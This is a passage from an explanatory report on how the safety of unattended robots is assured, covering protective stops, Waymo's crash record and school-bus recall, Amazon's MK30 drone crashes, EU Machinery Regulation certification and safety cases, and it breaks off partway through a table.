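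| Situation | Danger if the power goes off | Safer state | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in an emergency exit | It blocks people's way out | Parked beside the exit | Drive, steering and obstacle detection |
| Walking humanoid | It falls over | Standing balanced | Balance software, sensors and leg motors |
| Drone in flight | It falls from the sky | Landed in a clear place | Rotors, flight control and battery |
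| Robot arm holding a heavy part | It may drop the part | Holding the part still | Gripper and brakes |

All four safer states depend on equipment that might itself be causing the problem. A drone's flight software must also detect landings correctly. In 2024, two Amazon drones crashed in tests after wrongly registering a landing and switching off their rotors.

Ding and colleagues examine this difficulty for the humanoid. In a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine, the emergency stop, controller and two contactors together have about seven dangerous failures per billion hours, well within level e. The humanoid cannot use contactors to cut its power because it would fall. Stopping it safely depends on the manufacturer's balance software, which has no known failure rate, so nobody can calculate a level for the complete safety function. The robot may also have to finish a step before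 standing still, and stopping too abruptly could make it fall.

The robot's communication link was cut 12 times, in four different ways, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds each time. Twelve trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 22%.

A sudden stop can also be dangerous because of the task, for example when the robot is halfway through moving a container of acid. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define an approved way to end each action. At random moments, they can then withdraw the robot's permission to act and compare its behaviour with the approved ending. For the night robot, the test should include times when it is in a doorway or on a ramp.

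### Restarting with nobody there

Ding and colleagues require a person to reset the robot after every stop, in line with the principle in machinery standards that a machine must not restart automatically. This is reasonable in a factory with an operator nearby, but if the night robot stops for the cleaner at one in the morning, it may stand in the aisle until the day shift arrives.

Safe-ROS instead lets the robot move again once the stop signals end. The robot can then continue the night's work, but the signals may have ended because the cleaner has bent down below the scanner's plane. A compromise is to let the robot restart by itself only after a stop for an obstacle, and only when the zone has been clear for several seconds and a different sensor also shows it is clear. After a collision or a fault in the safety function, the robot would wait for a person.

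Automatic recovery also leaves some work for people. Five of *RoboMonitor*'s 40 real packing trials remained incomplete. The operator of an unattended robot needs to know how many such cases to expect in a night, and what the robot will block while it waits. The studies above provide little of this information, because Ding and colleagues left false stops to a later study and Benjumea and colleagues did not count them.

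### The dispute over learned perception

Protective stops are simple partly because they do not distinguish people from other objects. A learned detector could tell them apart and also find people outside the scanner's plane. Safety engineers disagree about whether to ever rely on one to stop the robot.

Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* that the safety layer should be independent of AI and follow "defined, verifiable logic", though he accepts AI for navigation. A learned model may behave unpredictably in an unusual situation, and nobody may be able to explain why afterwards. MarketScale identifies Bearman as chief administrative and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, which sells warehouse robots and so benefits when customers trust them.

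This argument is stronger because learned mistakes differ from wear. Contactors wear out at different times, so engineers can estimate a failure rate from many examples. But every copy of a neural network makes the same mistake with the same image, so if one robot fails to recognise a crouching person in a dark coat, every robot in the fleet will fail on that image too. Engineers also cannot prove that the network detects every person.

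Supporters of learned detection point to hazards that simple sensors miss. NVIDIA proposes AI safety agents that use cameras throughout a building and could warn a robot about someone behind a corner. The company, which sells the platform for these agents and runs a laboratory that inspects such systems, promises better protection and fewer slowdowns. In Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *The Rise of Human-Robot Interaction*, the robot safety supplier FORT Robotics also presents human-detection models as the next generation of warehouse safety.

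Bearman's own example partly supports this side. In 2018 a robot in a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Bearman blames the lack of a site risk assessment, since the safety system did not account for the robot's cargo. A system that could recognise the can might have helped where even a perfectly reliable laser scanner would not.

*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes a design for orchard robots that uses several methods to detect pedestrians in camera and LiDAR data, rather than relying on one learned model. Some of these methods are simple enough to run on a microcontroller. All of them send their results to a level e safety controller, which compares the parts of the system and controls the emergency stop. The proposal advises against one particular neural network for LiDAR data because its algorithm is too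 similar to the one used for the cameras.

Avoiding similar methods reduces the risk of common-cause failure, in which one condition makes both sensors fail. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss one person in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person in one case in 10,000. If dust also blinds both in one case in 1,000, they both miss about 11 people in 10,000. The controller's level e rating does not change this, because the controller cannot react to a person neither sensor detects.

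Much of the disagreement depends on what the learned detector is allowed to do. If it can only add stops, its mistakes mainly delay the robot, and the certified scanner still stops the robot for anyone in its zone. Bearman's argument does not rule out this use. If the detector can cancel a stop, shrink the protected zone or allow a higher speed, a person it misses can get hurt. NVIDIA's promise of fewer slowdowns may depend on letting the detector do these things, unless the cameras just help robots choose emptier routes.

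This compromise works in a warehouse, where a certified scanner can provide the basic protection. In an orchard, leaves and branches may fill the protected zone, and a scanner that stopped the robot for every object would hardly let it move. The owner may then have to choose between using a learned detector without a proven failure rate and having a person walk beside the robot.

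## What operating records and accident reports show

An operating record can show how often robots hurt people at work, if it is long enough and somebody counts the injuries. A certified scanner and a proof both make injuries less likely, but neither measures how often they happen.

### How many clean hours a fleet needs

Suppose the maker of the night inspection robot wants to show that the robot seriously injures someone at most once in a million hours. By the rule of three, this takes about 3 million hours of operation without a serious injury. A hundred robots would need 3.4 years if they ran non-stop, and just over ten years if they worked eight hours a night.

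Any serious injury during that time lengthens the wait. The table gives the hours needed to support the same limit with 95% confidence.

| Serious injuries in the record | Hours needed | Time for 100 robots running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 5.4 years |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 7.2 years |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 8.8 years |

The calculation assumes that the software never changes. If the maker updates it every month, the fleet runs each version for only about 73,000 hours. A month without injuries then supports an upper limit of one injury in 24,000 hours, which is 41 times the target rate. The maker can combine hours from several versions only if it has separate evidence that no update made the robot more dangerous.

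A large fleet can also log many hours while its robots are still fairly new. The 100 robots reach 3 million incident-free hours in 3.4 years. If their brakes tend to wear out in the fifth year, those hours will not include any operation with worn brakes.

### The driverless-car record

Driverless taxis have the most detailed public record. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the number of crashes involving these cars with the number expected if average human drivers had driven the same distance in the same areas. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Those in the first three rows are calculated from differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

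| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Data on Waymo's crashes come from reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A standing NHTSA order requires operators of automated driving systems to report even minor contact that causes damage. Data on human drivers come from police crash reports and estimates of the distance people drive. Waymo uses data from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

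Police records miss about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human drivers' figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those two comparisons.

It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them. Dividing the one crash by 200 miles would make the driverless car look twice as dangerous as the human drivers.

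At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, Waymo's fleet would have taken 13.6 million hours to drive 271.3 million miles. Three serious crashes in that time are consistent with a rate of up to 0.6 per million hours, which would meet the target for the night robot. But this record combines many software versions. To show that one version has a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers, Waymo would need about 14 million miles on that version without a serious crash. The fleet drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026, so it could drive that distance in about four weeks.

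According to Quartz (2026), analysts and critics object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, that severe crashes are too rare to give large counts, and that most of the data comes from Waymo or from studies with its partners.

The data show a benefit, but the counts are too small to measure its size precisely. If we treat the figure for human drivers as exact, three serious crashes are consistent with a reduction of 85% to 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown when it cannot get the report in time. Outsiders can compare Waymo's crash list with the federal reports, and NHTSA can investigate if those reports look incomplete, but the mileage figures come from Waymo.

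Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, so it is not evidence of how safely the cars handle freeway roadworks. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company off the state's freeways in November 2026, after its cars encountered construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo's human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so its advantage over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller than the comparison suggests.

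The results also differ widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. The reduction may be smaller for front-to-rear crashes because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

### Supervised hours and other robots

Waymo's total excludes the miles its cars drove with a human driver on board. A supervised record measures the robot and the supervisor together. If the supervisor prevents nine out of ten serious injuries, 3 million hours without a serious injury support an upper limit of one per million hours with supervision, but ten per million without it. Usually nobody knows how many injuries the supervisor prevented.

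A log of interventions gives some idea of how often a robot would injure someone if it ran unsupervised. Suppose a technician follows a robot for 3,000 hours of night work and presses the stop button six times. Without those stops, the robot might have injured no one, or it might have injured someone all six times, an average of once every 500 hours. The maker can narrow this range by recreating each situation in a simulator and letting the robot continue without being stopped. But the log will leave out other things the technician did to prevent accidents, such as moving a hose out of the aisle or asking a cleaner to wait.

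Even Waymo's driverless miles include some human help, because the cars can send questions to remote staff. An operator could not rely on that record alone to show that the same cars would be safe without those staff.

Comparable figures for other robots are hard to find. The federal reporting order applies to automated driving systems, so it does not cover a robot inside a plant. Serve's figures for its delivery robots count interventions, not injuries. An inspection company could have thousands of hours without an incident and still have no human benchmark, because nobody records how often human inspectors bump into people.

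The Machine Record is a privately run public register of incidents involving commercial robots. Its entry *NHTSA opened a recall query* draws on three news reports about Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses. The entry is dated to the day NHTSA opened an inquiry, so it covers many separate events on the road. Engineers can use such a register to find cases to study, but dividing its number of entries by a robot's working hours would not give a failure rate.

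### Two drones that switched off in flight

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software for its MK30 delivery drone in Pendleton, Oregon. One drone cut the power to its six propellers at 217 feet (66 m) and fell. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 m). Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) carries Bloomberg's account, based on documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Faulty lidar readings made the software register a landing, so it shut down the propellers. A fall from 66 m takes about four seconds, which gives a remote operator almost no chance to react.

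The NTSB's record, as copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, lists no injuries and gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more easily confused by rain, but Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* cites the NTSB's final report that there was no rain in the area that day. The update is therefore a well-supported cause, but the role of rain is doubtful.

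The previous model, the MK27, had another way to detect a landing. Its "squat switches" were metal prongs that confirmed contact with the ground, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. Amazon left them off the MK30. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* reports that three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the switches might have prevented the crashes.

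In Futurism's *Droning On*, an Amazon spokesperson calls Bloomberg's reporting "misleading" and says it is "irresponsible" to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. According to Slashdot, Amazon also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. Amazon paused its experimental flights soon afterwards to change the software, but said the crashes were not the "primary reason".

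Amazon is right that nobody can rerun the accident with the switches fitted. A switch can also fail. One stuck in the "landed" position adds no protection, and one stuck in the "flying" position may leave the propellers turning next to a customer. But the software can check the switch on every flight, because it should change position shortly after take-off.

A much simpler test could have caught the fault before the flight. The developers could have fed the landing software a false lidar height while every other sensor indicated that the drone was high in the air, then checked that the propellers kept turning. This test works whether the false height comes from rain, dirt or a programming error. Replaying old flight recordings through the new software might also have revealed the wrong heights, but if they occurred only in rain, the recordings would have had to come from wet flights.

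The field trial found the fault at a test site, where two drones were lost in crashes. A crash there in 2021 had set a field on fire, so even a test site needs precautions. Grounding every drone with the new software after the first crash might have saved the second drone, but only if that drone could have landed safely within four minutes.

Amazon later tested the MK30's fallback for an interrupted delivery. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a February 2025 flight in which staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30 as it hovered there. The flight ended in a collision that badly damaged the MK30. This kind of test is useful because a drone that can climb away from a cart and land to avoid another aircraft may still have nowhere to go when it meets both at once.

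In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same obstacle within minutes of each other. An aircraft owners' association quoted in Flying magazine took this as a sign of a "systemic problem". In both pairs of crashes, the second drone probably failed for the same reason as the first, so the operating hours of a fleet with identical software are not independent trials.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

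Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began to slow or stop for such buses and then drive on too early. The company explained why in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. The fault was an interaction bug, meaning that it came from how components worked together rather than from any one of them.

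On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in such situations.

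The Austin school district was still concerned, and in a letter that NHTSA has published, it counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district about the software updates. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, because the rollout took until 17 November, but that cannot explain the violations after that date. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that the district's count had risen to 24 by January.

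*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes a case from 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. There was no crash. The findings are preliminary.

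The August fault does not seem to explain this case, because the car had stopped correctly and moved only after a person gave it a wrong answer. Even a fully effective fix to the prediction software might not have prevented the incident.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether the remedy was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts the number covered at nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes NHTSA's filing as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November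 2025, when Waymo finished the update. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March.

Both statements are hard to interpret without the number of buses the cars met. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. Suppose NHTSA had identified 40 incidents in those nine weeks and 60 in 30 school weeks afterwards. Most incidents would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. NHTSA keeps the real totals confidential, so outsiders cannot do this calculation.

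Waymo's figure could reflect a real improvement. The 12 citations in its recall filing came within seven weeks, and at that rate its cars would have collected more than 30 in 20 school weeks. But schools close in summer, and a car is cited only if someone records and reports it. The cars may also have met fewer buses, since the Austin district had asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. If Waymo did so, citations would have fallen even if the software hadn't changed.

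A simulated test could have caught the August fault. The test would put the car behind a stopped school bus, with other traffic around, and require the car's speed to stay at zero until the bus driver retracts the stop arm. It would have to run that long, because the car would have passed a test that ended as soon as it stopped. A model checker could also have found the conflict between the rule to wait for the bus and the rule to clear the road, if the model allowed wrong predictions.

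The January case is a reason to test the remote staff. The company could mix recorded scenes with known answers into their normal work and measure how often they make mistakes. It could also require a second opinion before letting a car pass a possible school bus. A wrong "no" can send a car past a child who is crossing the road, which is worse than the short delay a wrong "yes" causes the passenger.

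NHTSA is also investigating an accident on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed its required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The document that opened the investigation doesn't establish a fault in the car, so it is too early to name a check that would have prevented the accident.

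### What incident reports leave out

Waymo's crash statistics exclude school bus violations that did not involve a collision, so a car can violate child-safety rules hundreds of times and keep a clean crash record until it hits a child. Counts of these violations also differ depending on who collected them.

| Who counted | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, recall filing | 12 | Citations it linked to the August fault, from 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
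| Austin ISD, letter in late 2025 | 19 | Violations since the start of the school year |
| Austin ISD, January 2026 | 24 | Violations since the start of the school year |
| Atlanta's public schools | 6 | Violations they recorded |
| NHTSA, recall query | 8 | Citations from Austin only, with the overall total confidential |

Bot Mutiny found no explanation for why NHTSA's figure for Austin is lower than the school district's. The police or the school district may not issue a citation for every violation, which may partly explain the difference.

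Austin could count violations because its school buses carry cameras that film passing cars. In the industrial plant at night, the robot's log may be the only record of an accident. If the robot brushes against a cleaner's arm too lightly to trigger its bumper, the log won't show the contact, and the operator will learn of it only if the cleaner reports it. A robot with poor sensors can therefore record fewer contacts than one that detects every touch. Human drivers usually know when they have crashed, yet about 60% of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police.

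Accident reports also make faults look easier to find than they were. The right test is obvious once we know that a drone registered a landing while flying at 66 m, but before the accident it was one of thousands of possible tests. It is fairer to ask whether a careful team would have chosen it without hindsight. For the drones, such a team probably would have, because any hazard analysis of a drone should include losing power in flight, and a false landing signal is one of the few ways the software itself can cause that.

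Few engineers would have predicted that better forecasts of other drivers' intentions would make a car leave a stopped school bus too early. They did not need to, because "Stay stopped until the arm goes in" specifies the result, so a test of that rule can catch failures whose causes nobody has thought of. The same is true of the drone's rule that the propellers must not stop in the air. A team that writes its tests only from past accident reports will tend to check for the last cause. For example, the Waymo car that stopped correctly in January would have passed a test for the fault in the August release.

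## What certification and outside assessment check

A robot's maker can do its own testing, proofs and monitoring without showing the results to anyone outside the company. In certification, another organisation declares in writing that the product meets specified requirements. For unattended robots, most of those requirements concern safety functions such as the protective stop, and few concern the autonomy stack.

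### How an assessment proceeds

Suppose the maker of the night inspection robot hires a certification company. They first agree on the scope, for example one version of the hardware and software, used indoors on dry floors at up to 1.5 m/s. The result will apply only to that version under those conditions.

The assessor then checks the maker's hazard analysis for missing hazards. The maker must also justify the reliability required of each safety function. ISO 13849-1, which defines performance levels a to e, includes a method for choosing the required level based on how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. The table gives the levels for serious injuries, meaning death or lasting harm.

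| How often people are exposed | Can they usually avoid the harm? | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom | Yes | c |
| Seldom | No | d |
| Often | Yes | d |
| Often | No | e |

The night robot could knock a cleaner down a flight of steps, so the injury counts as serious. Cleaners seldom come in, but they can't be relied on to avoid a robot in the dark, so the protective stop needs level d. If the plant starts a night shift, people will be near the robot more often, and the stop will need level e.

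Next the assessor reviews the evidence, which includes circuit diagrams, failure-rate calculations, the safety function's program code and test records. Assessors often watch or repeat some tests, such as unplugging the scanner to see if the robot stops. If they are satisfied, they issue a certificate that names the product and the requirements it met. Certifiers also have rules that apply after the certificate is issued. For example, TÜV Rheinland's *Testing and Certification Regulation for Machinery* (2026) has sections on how a company may use its certificate and on periodic review.

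The maker normally has to report later changes that could affect the result, but which changes those are depends on the scope of the assessment. The developer shortened the night robot's braking distance from 2.5 m to 2 m by changing the planner. An assessor who had examined only the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes would have had no reason to look at that change.

### The manufacturer's declaration and the outside body

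In the European Union, a machine must carry a CE mark, applied by the manufacturer, before anyone may sell it. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, defines the mark as the manufacturer's own indication that the machine meets the law. For most machines, the manufacturer checks the design, keeps the technical documents and signs a declaration of conformity, and no outside review of this work is required.

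Other machines need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess them. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists the Regulation's annexes, which offer three ways to involve one. In a type-examination, the body examines the design, and the manufacturer makes sure every later machine matches it. In full quality assurance, the body approves and audits the manufacturer's quality system. In unit verification, it examines a single machine. A robot maker that updates its software every month may prefer full quality assurance, because a type-examination covers one design, while the quality system also covers how the company develops the next one.

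The Regulation divides the machines that need special procedures into two parts, A and B. According to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, Part A machines always need a notified body. The manufacturer of a Part B machine may declare conformity alone if it fully applies harmonised standards (those the EU has officially recognised) that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise, that machine needs a notified body too. In April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first decision recognising standards under the Regulation.

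Neither part lists a robot merely because it is autonomous. If the night robot detects people with an ordinary laser scanner, its maker can declare the whole machine safe without an outside assessment, even if a neural network steers it.

### Which standards cover which robots

Standards contain the detailed requirements, but each one covers a particular kind of machine.

| Standard | Status | What it requires | What it leaves out |
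|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, industrial robots | New edition in 2025 | Reliable safety functions, and a risk assessment of the finished workplace | Mobile robots without an arm |
| ISO 3691-4, driverless industrial trucks | Second edition in 2023 | Reliable braking and detection of people, and checks of the site's routes and zones | Extra hazards in public areas and explosive atmospheres |
| ISO 13482, personal-care robots | Published in 2014, with a revision drafted since | Protective measures for robots that fetch things, support a person's movements or carry people | Industrial, medical, military and flying robots |
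| ISO 25785-1, balancing and legged industrial robots | Drafting began in 2025 | Planned rules for robots that stay upright only through active control | Robots that are stable without power |
| UL 4600, autonomous products | First edition in 2020, third in 2023 | A safety case for the whole product, and an independent assessment of it | A pass mark, such as a number of test miles or an acceptable risk |

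A wheeled inspection robot without an arm fits none of the ISO standards well. ISO's definition of an industrial robot requires an arm, and this robot doesn't carry loads as a truck does. The American standard R15.08, whose first part dates from 2020, covers industrial mobile robots without arms. A maker outside the United States would probably start from ISO's truck standard. For sites with explosive gases, like those where ANYbotics' robot works, the maker would have to look for further rules.

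The truck standard uses two cylinders to test whether a truck detects people. One is 70 mm wide and 400 mm high and represents a leg, and the other is 200 mm wide and 600 mm long and represents a person lying on the floor. The cylinders give every laboratory the same clear way to judge whether a truck passes, but neither represents a person leaning in from above.

The ISO standards largely deal with a bad planner by limiting the harm it can do. That approach is harder to apply to a humanoid, which needs its balance software even to stop safely. Because no standard for such robots was finished, Ding and colleagues had to base their humanoid's safety function on general machinery standards.

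UL 4600 is a standard for products that run without a human supervisor, and it covers the planner, the learned models and maintenance. The maker must argue that the whole product is acceptably safe and address long lists of possible problems. But UL 4600 sets no acceptable accident rate, so two makers could follow it and accept very different risks.

### Machine learning under the Machinery Regulation

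The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Part A of its list has six categories, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Two of them are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. Part A categories must pose a serious risk and meet a further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk. Learned perception probably meets both of these further conditions.

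The notified body assesses only a machine's built-in learning system. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery agreed on this reading in its *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026), guidance that the Machinery Expert Group endorsed. If the night robot's maker replaced the laser scanner with a learned detector, a notified body would have to assess the detector, but the maker could still assess the rest of the robot without one.

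The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. Most robots' neural networks stop learning before the robots leave the factory. If the term covers only models that keep learning in use, the maker of a robot with a fixed network could avoid outside assessment. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance blog, favours the wider reading, which covers models regardless of when they learned. That reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because a fixed network is just as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning.

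The Commission's official guide could help settle the question, although it will not be legally binding. Only four of its chapters, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration, were available in November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The drafting group had not fully approved its text on AI safety functions and was still finishing the explanations of autonomous mobile machines.

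The requirements for AI are also incomplete. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, amended both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. For up to 18 months, notified bodies may have to assess learned safety functions against requirements written for machinery in general. In the meantime, manufacturers can use any harmonised standards that exist under the AI Act.

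The Regulation excludes aircraft and most road vehicles, so it does not cover Amazon's delivery drones or Waymo's cars. It also excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, and machines designed for nuclear installations if complying could undermine nuclear safety.

A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years, but the robot may change much sooner. Under the Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties. This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength.

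If the plant's owner shortens the night robot's braking distance in a settings menu, the risk goes up. But the maker supplied the menu and so presumably foresaw the change. In that case the change would not count as a substantial modification, and the robot could keep its CE mark without a new conformity assessment. As an employer, the owner would still have to protect the cleaner.

### The Oxa tractor

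In December 2026 the British company Oxa gained what appears to be one of the first certificates for a learned safety function under the new Regulation. It covers a driverless terminal tractor, which tows trailers around ports and logistics yards. *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) reports that the German certification company TÜV SÜD assessed the tractor's perception, collision avoidance and protection against cyberattacks. Paul Newman, Oxa's chief executive, took the wider reading of the law when he told Browning that machinery relying on machine learning for safety functions "can no longer be self-declared" once the Regulation applies.

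The certificate does not cover the complete vehicle. Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) reports that Oxa takes responsibility for the vehicle through its own declaration of conformity, and that each site's operator must assess the risks there. A tractor that is safe in a closed yard may be unsafe where lorry drivers walk about. DGUV's *Automated driving vehicles on company premises* (2026), guidance from the German accident insurers, distinguishes premises open to the public, restricted areas with limited access, and areas that nobody may enter.

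The public accounts of the certificate omit the performance level, the speed limit, the weather conditions, the number of tests and how often the system failed to detect someone. They also do not state whether a conventional scanner backs up the learned detector, so the certificate does not settle the dispute over using AI to stop a robot. But it shows that a major certifier will accept learned perception in a safety function in at least one design.

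An earlier case shows why the certifier's own wording matters. In July 2025, Fernride, another maker of driverless terminal tractors, announced a TÜV SÜD certification under the old directive. The company said it confirmed that its platform, including the vehicle, sensors, computers and software, met EU safety standards (Fernride, 2025). TÜV SÜD (2025) described the same work more narrowly, as an assessment of the safety and cybersecurity concept, which can be sound even if the finished software has bugs. TÜV SÜD said the assessment prepared the way for further steps towards CE conformity.

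The first Oxa tractors are on their way to Dubai, where EU law does not apply. Port operators and insurers there can still use the certificate as evidence, but they would need to see its conditions to judge whether it applies to a hot, dusty port.

### A safety case for the night robot

A certificate usually gives a result without the reasoning behind it. A safety case sets out the reasoning as claims, each supported by an argument and evidence. The main claim for the night robot might be that it is safe enough to inspect one named plant at night, unattended, at up to 1.5 m/s. This claim would depend on several smaller claims.

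| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list covers the ways the robot is likely to hurt someone | Engineers, cleaners and maintenance staff searched for hazards separately and compared their lists | Hazard analysis, site visits and reports of near misses |
| The robot stops before it reaches a person walking at up to 1.6 m/s | Its protected zone extends 3 m, and the robot and the person together cover less than that while it stops | Stopping calculation, braking tests on the plant's wet floor and delays measured under full load |
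| The protective stop works when needed | It fails dangerously less than once in a million hours | Failure-rate calculation, the scanner's certificate and tests with deliberately broken parts |
| The robot does not restart into a person | It waits until two different sensors show a clear zone | Model checking of the restart rule, and trials with people kneeling and lying down |
| An update does not make these claims false | Nobody installs new software until the affected tests have passed | Update procedure, test results and a record of the installed versions |

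Each row needs a different kind of evidence, and a gap in any row weakens the main claim. If the robot runs eight hours a night, a stop that just meets the third claim has about a 0.3% chance of failing dangerously in a year. That is reassuring only if the second claim is also true, because even a perfectly reliable stop doesn't help if the zone is too short.

### Whether safety cases are written to persuade

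The team that writes a safety case usually wants to sell or operate the machine, so it may collect evidence that supports its claims and neglect evidence against them. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, and that its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway".

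Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe, and notes that little evidence shows that safety cases improve safety.

Supporters have responded by making the search for counterevidence part of the method. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby propose recording "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and answering each one. For the night robot, a defeater of the second claim is that a person on a platform is above the scanner's plane. The maker would have to add a sensor, ban platform work at night or narrow the claim. UL 4600's independent assessment is another safeguard, since an assessor has less reason than the maker to believe the conclusion in advance.

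Supporters can also point out that the same bias affects tests and hazard analyses, and that critics can at least see which step to attack in a written argument. This reply is good when critics can read the argument, but much weaker when the company keeps the safety case confidential and pays the only assessor who reads it.

### Fisher's route to certifying decisions

A safety case can include the robot's decisions, but it does not by itself provide a way to check them. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues note that regulators certify aircraft and cars but license their pilots and drivers separately. An autonomous system is both machine and operator, so they argue that its certification should also cover what a licence covers.

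They divide the system's behaviour into three layers. The examples for the night robot below illustrate how different methods could check each one.

| Layer | Example for the night robot | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions: immediate control of the machine | Braking when somebody enters the protected zone | Tests, reachability analysis and failure-rate calculations |
| Rules: explicit instructions and laws | Never park in front of an emergency exit | Model checking of the decision program |
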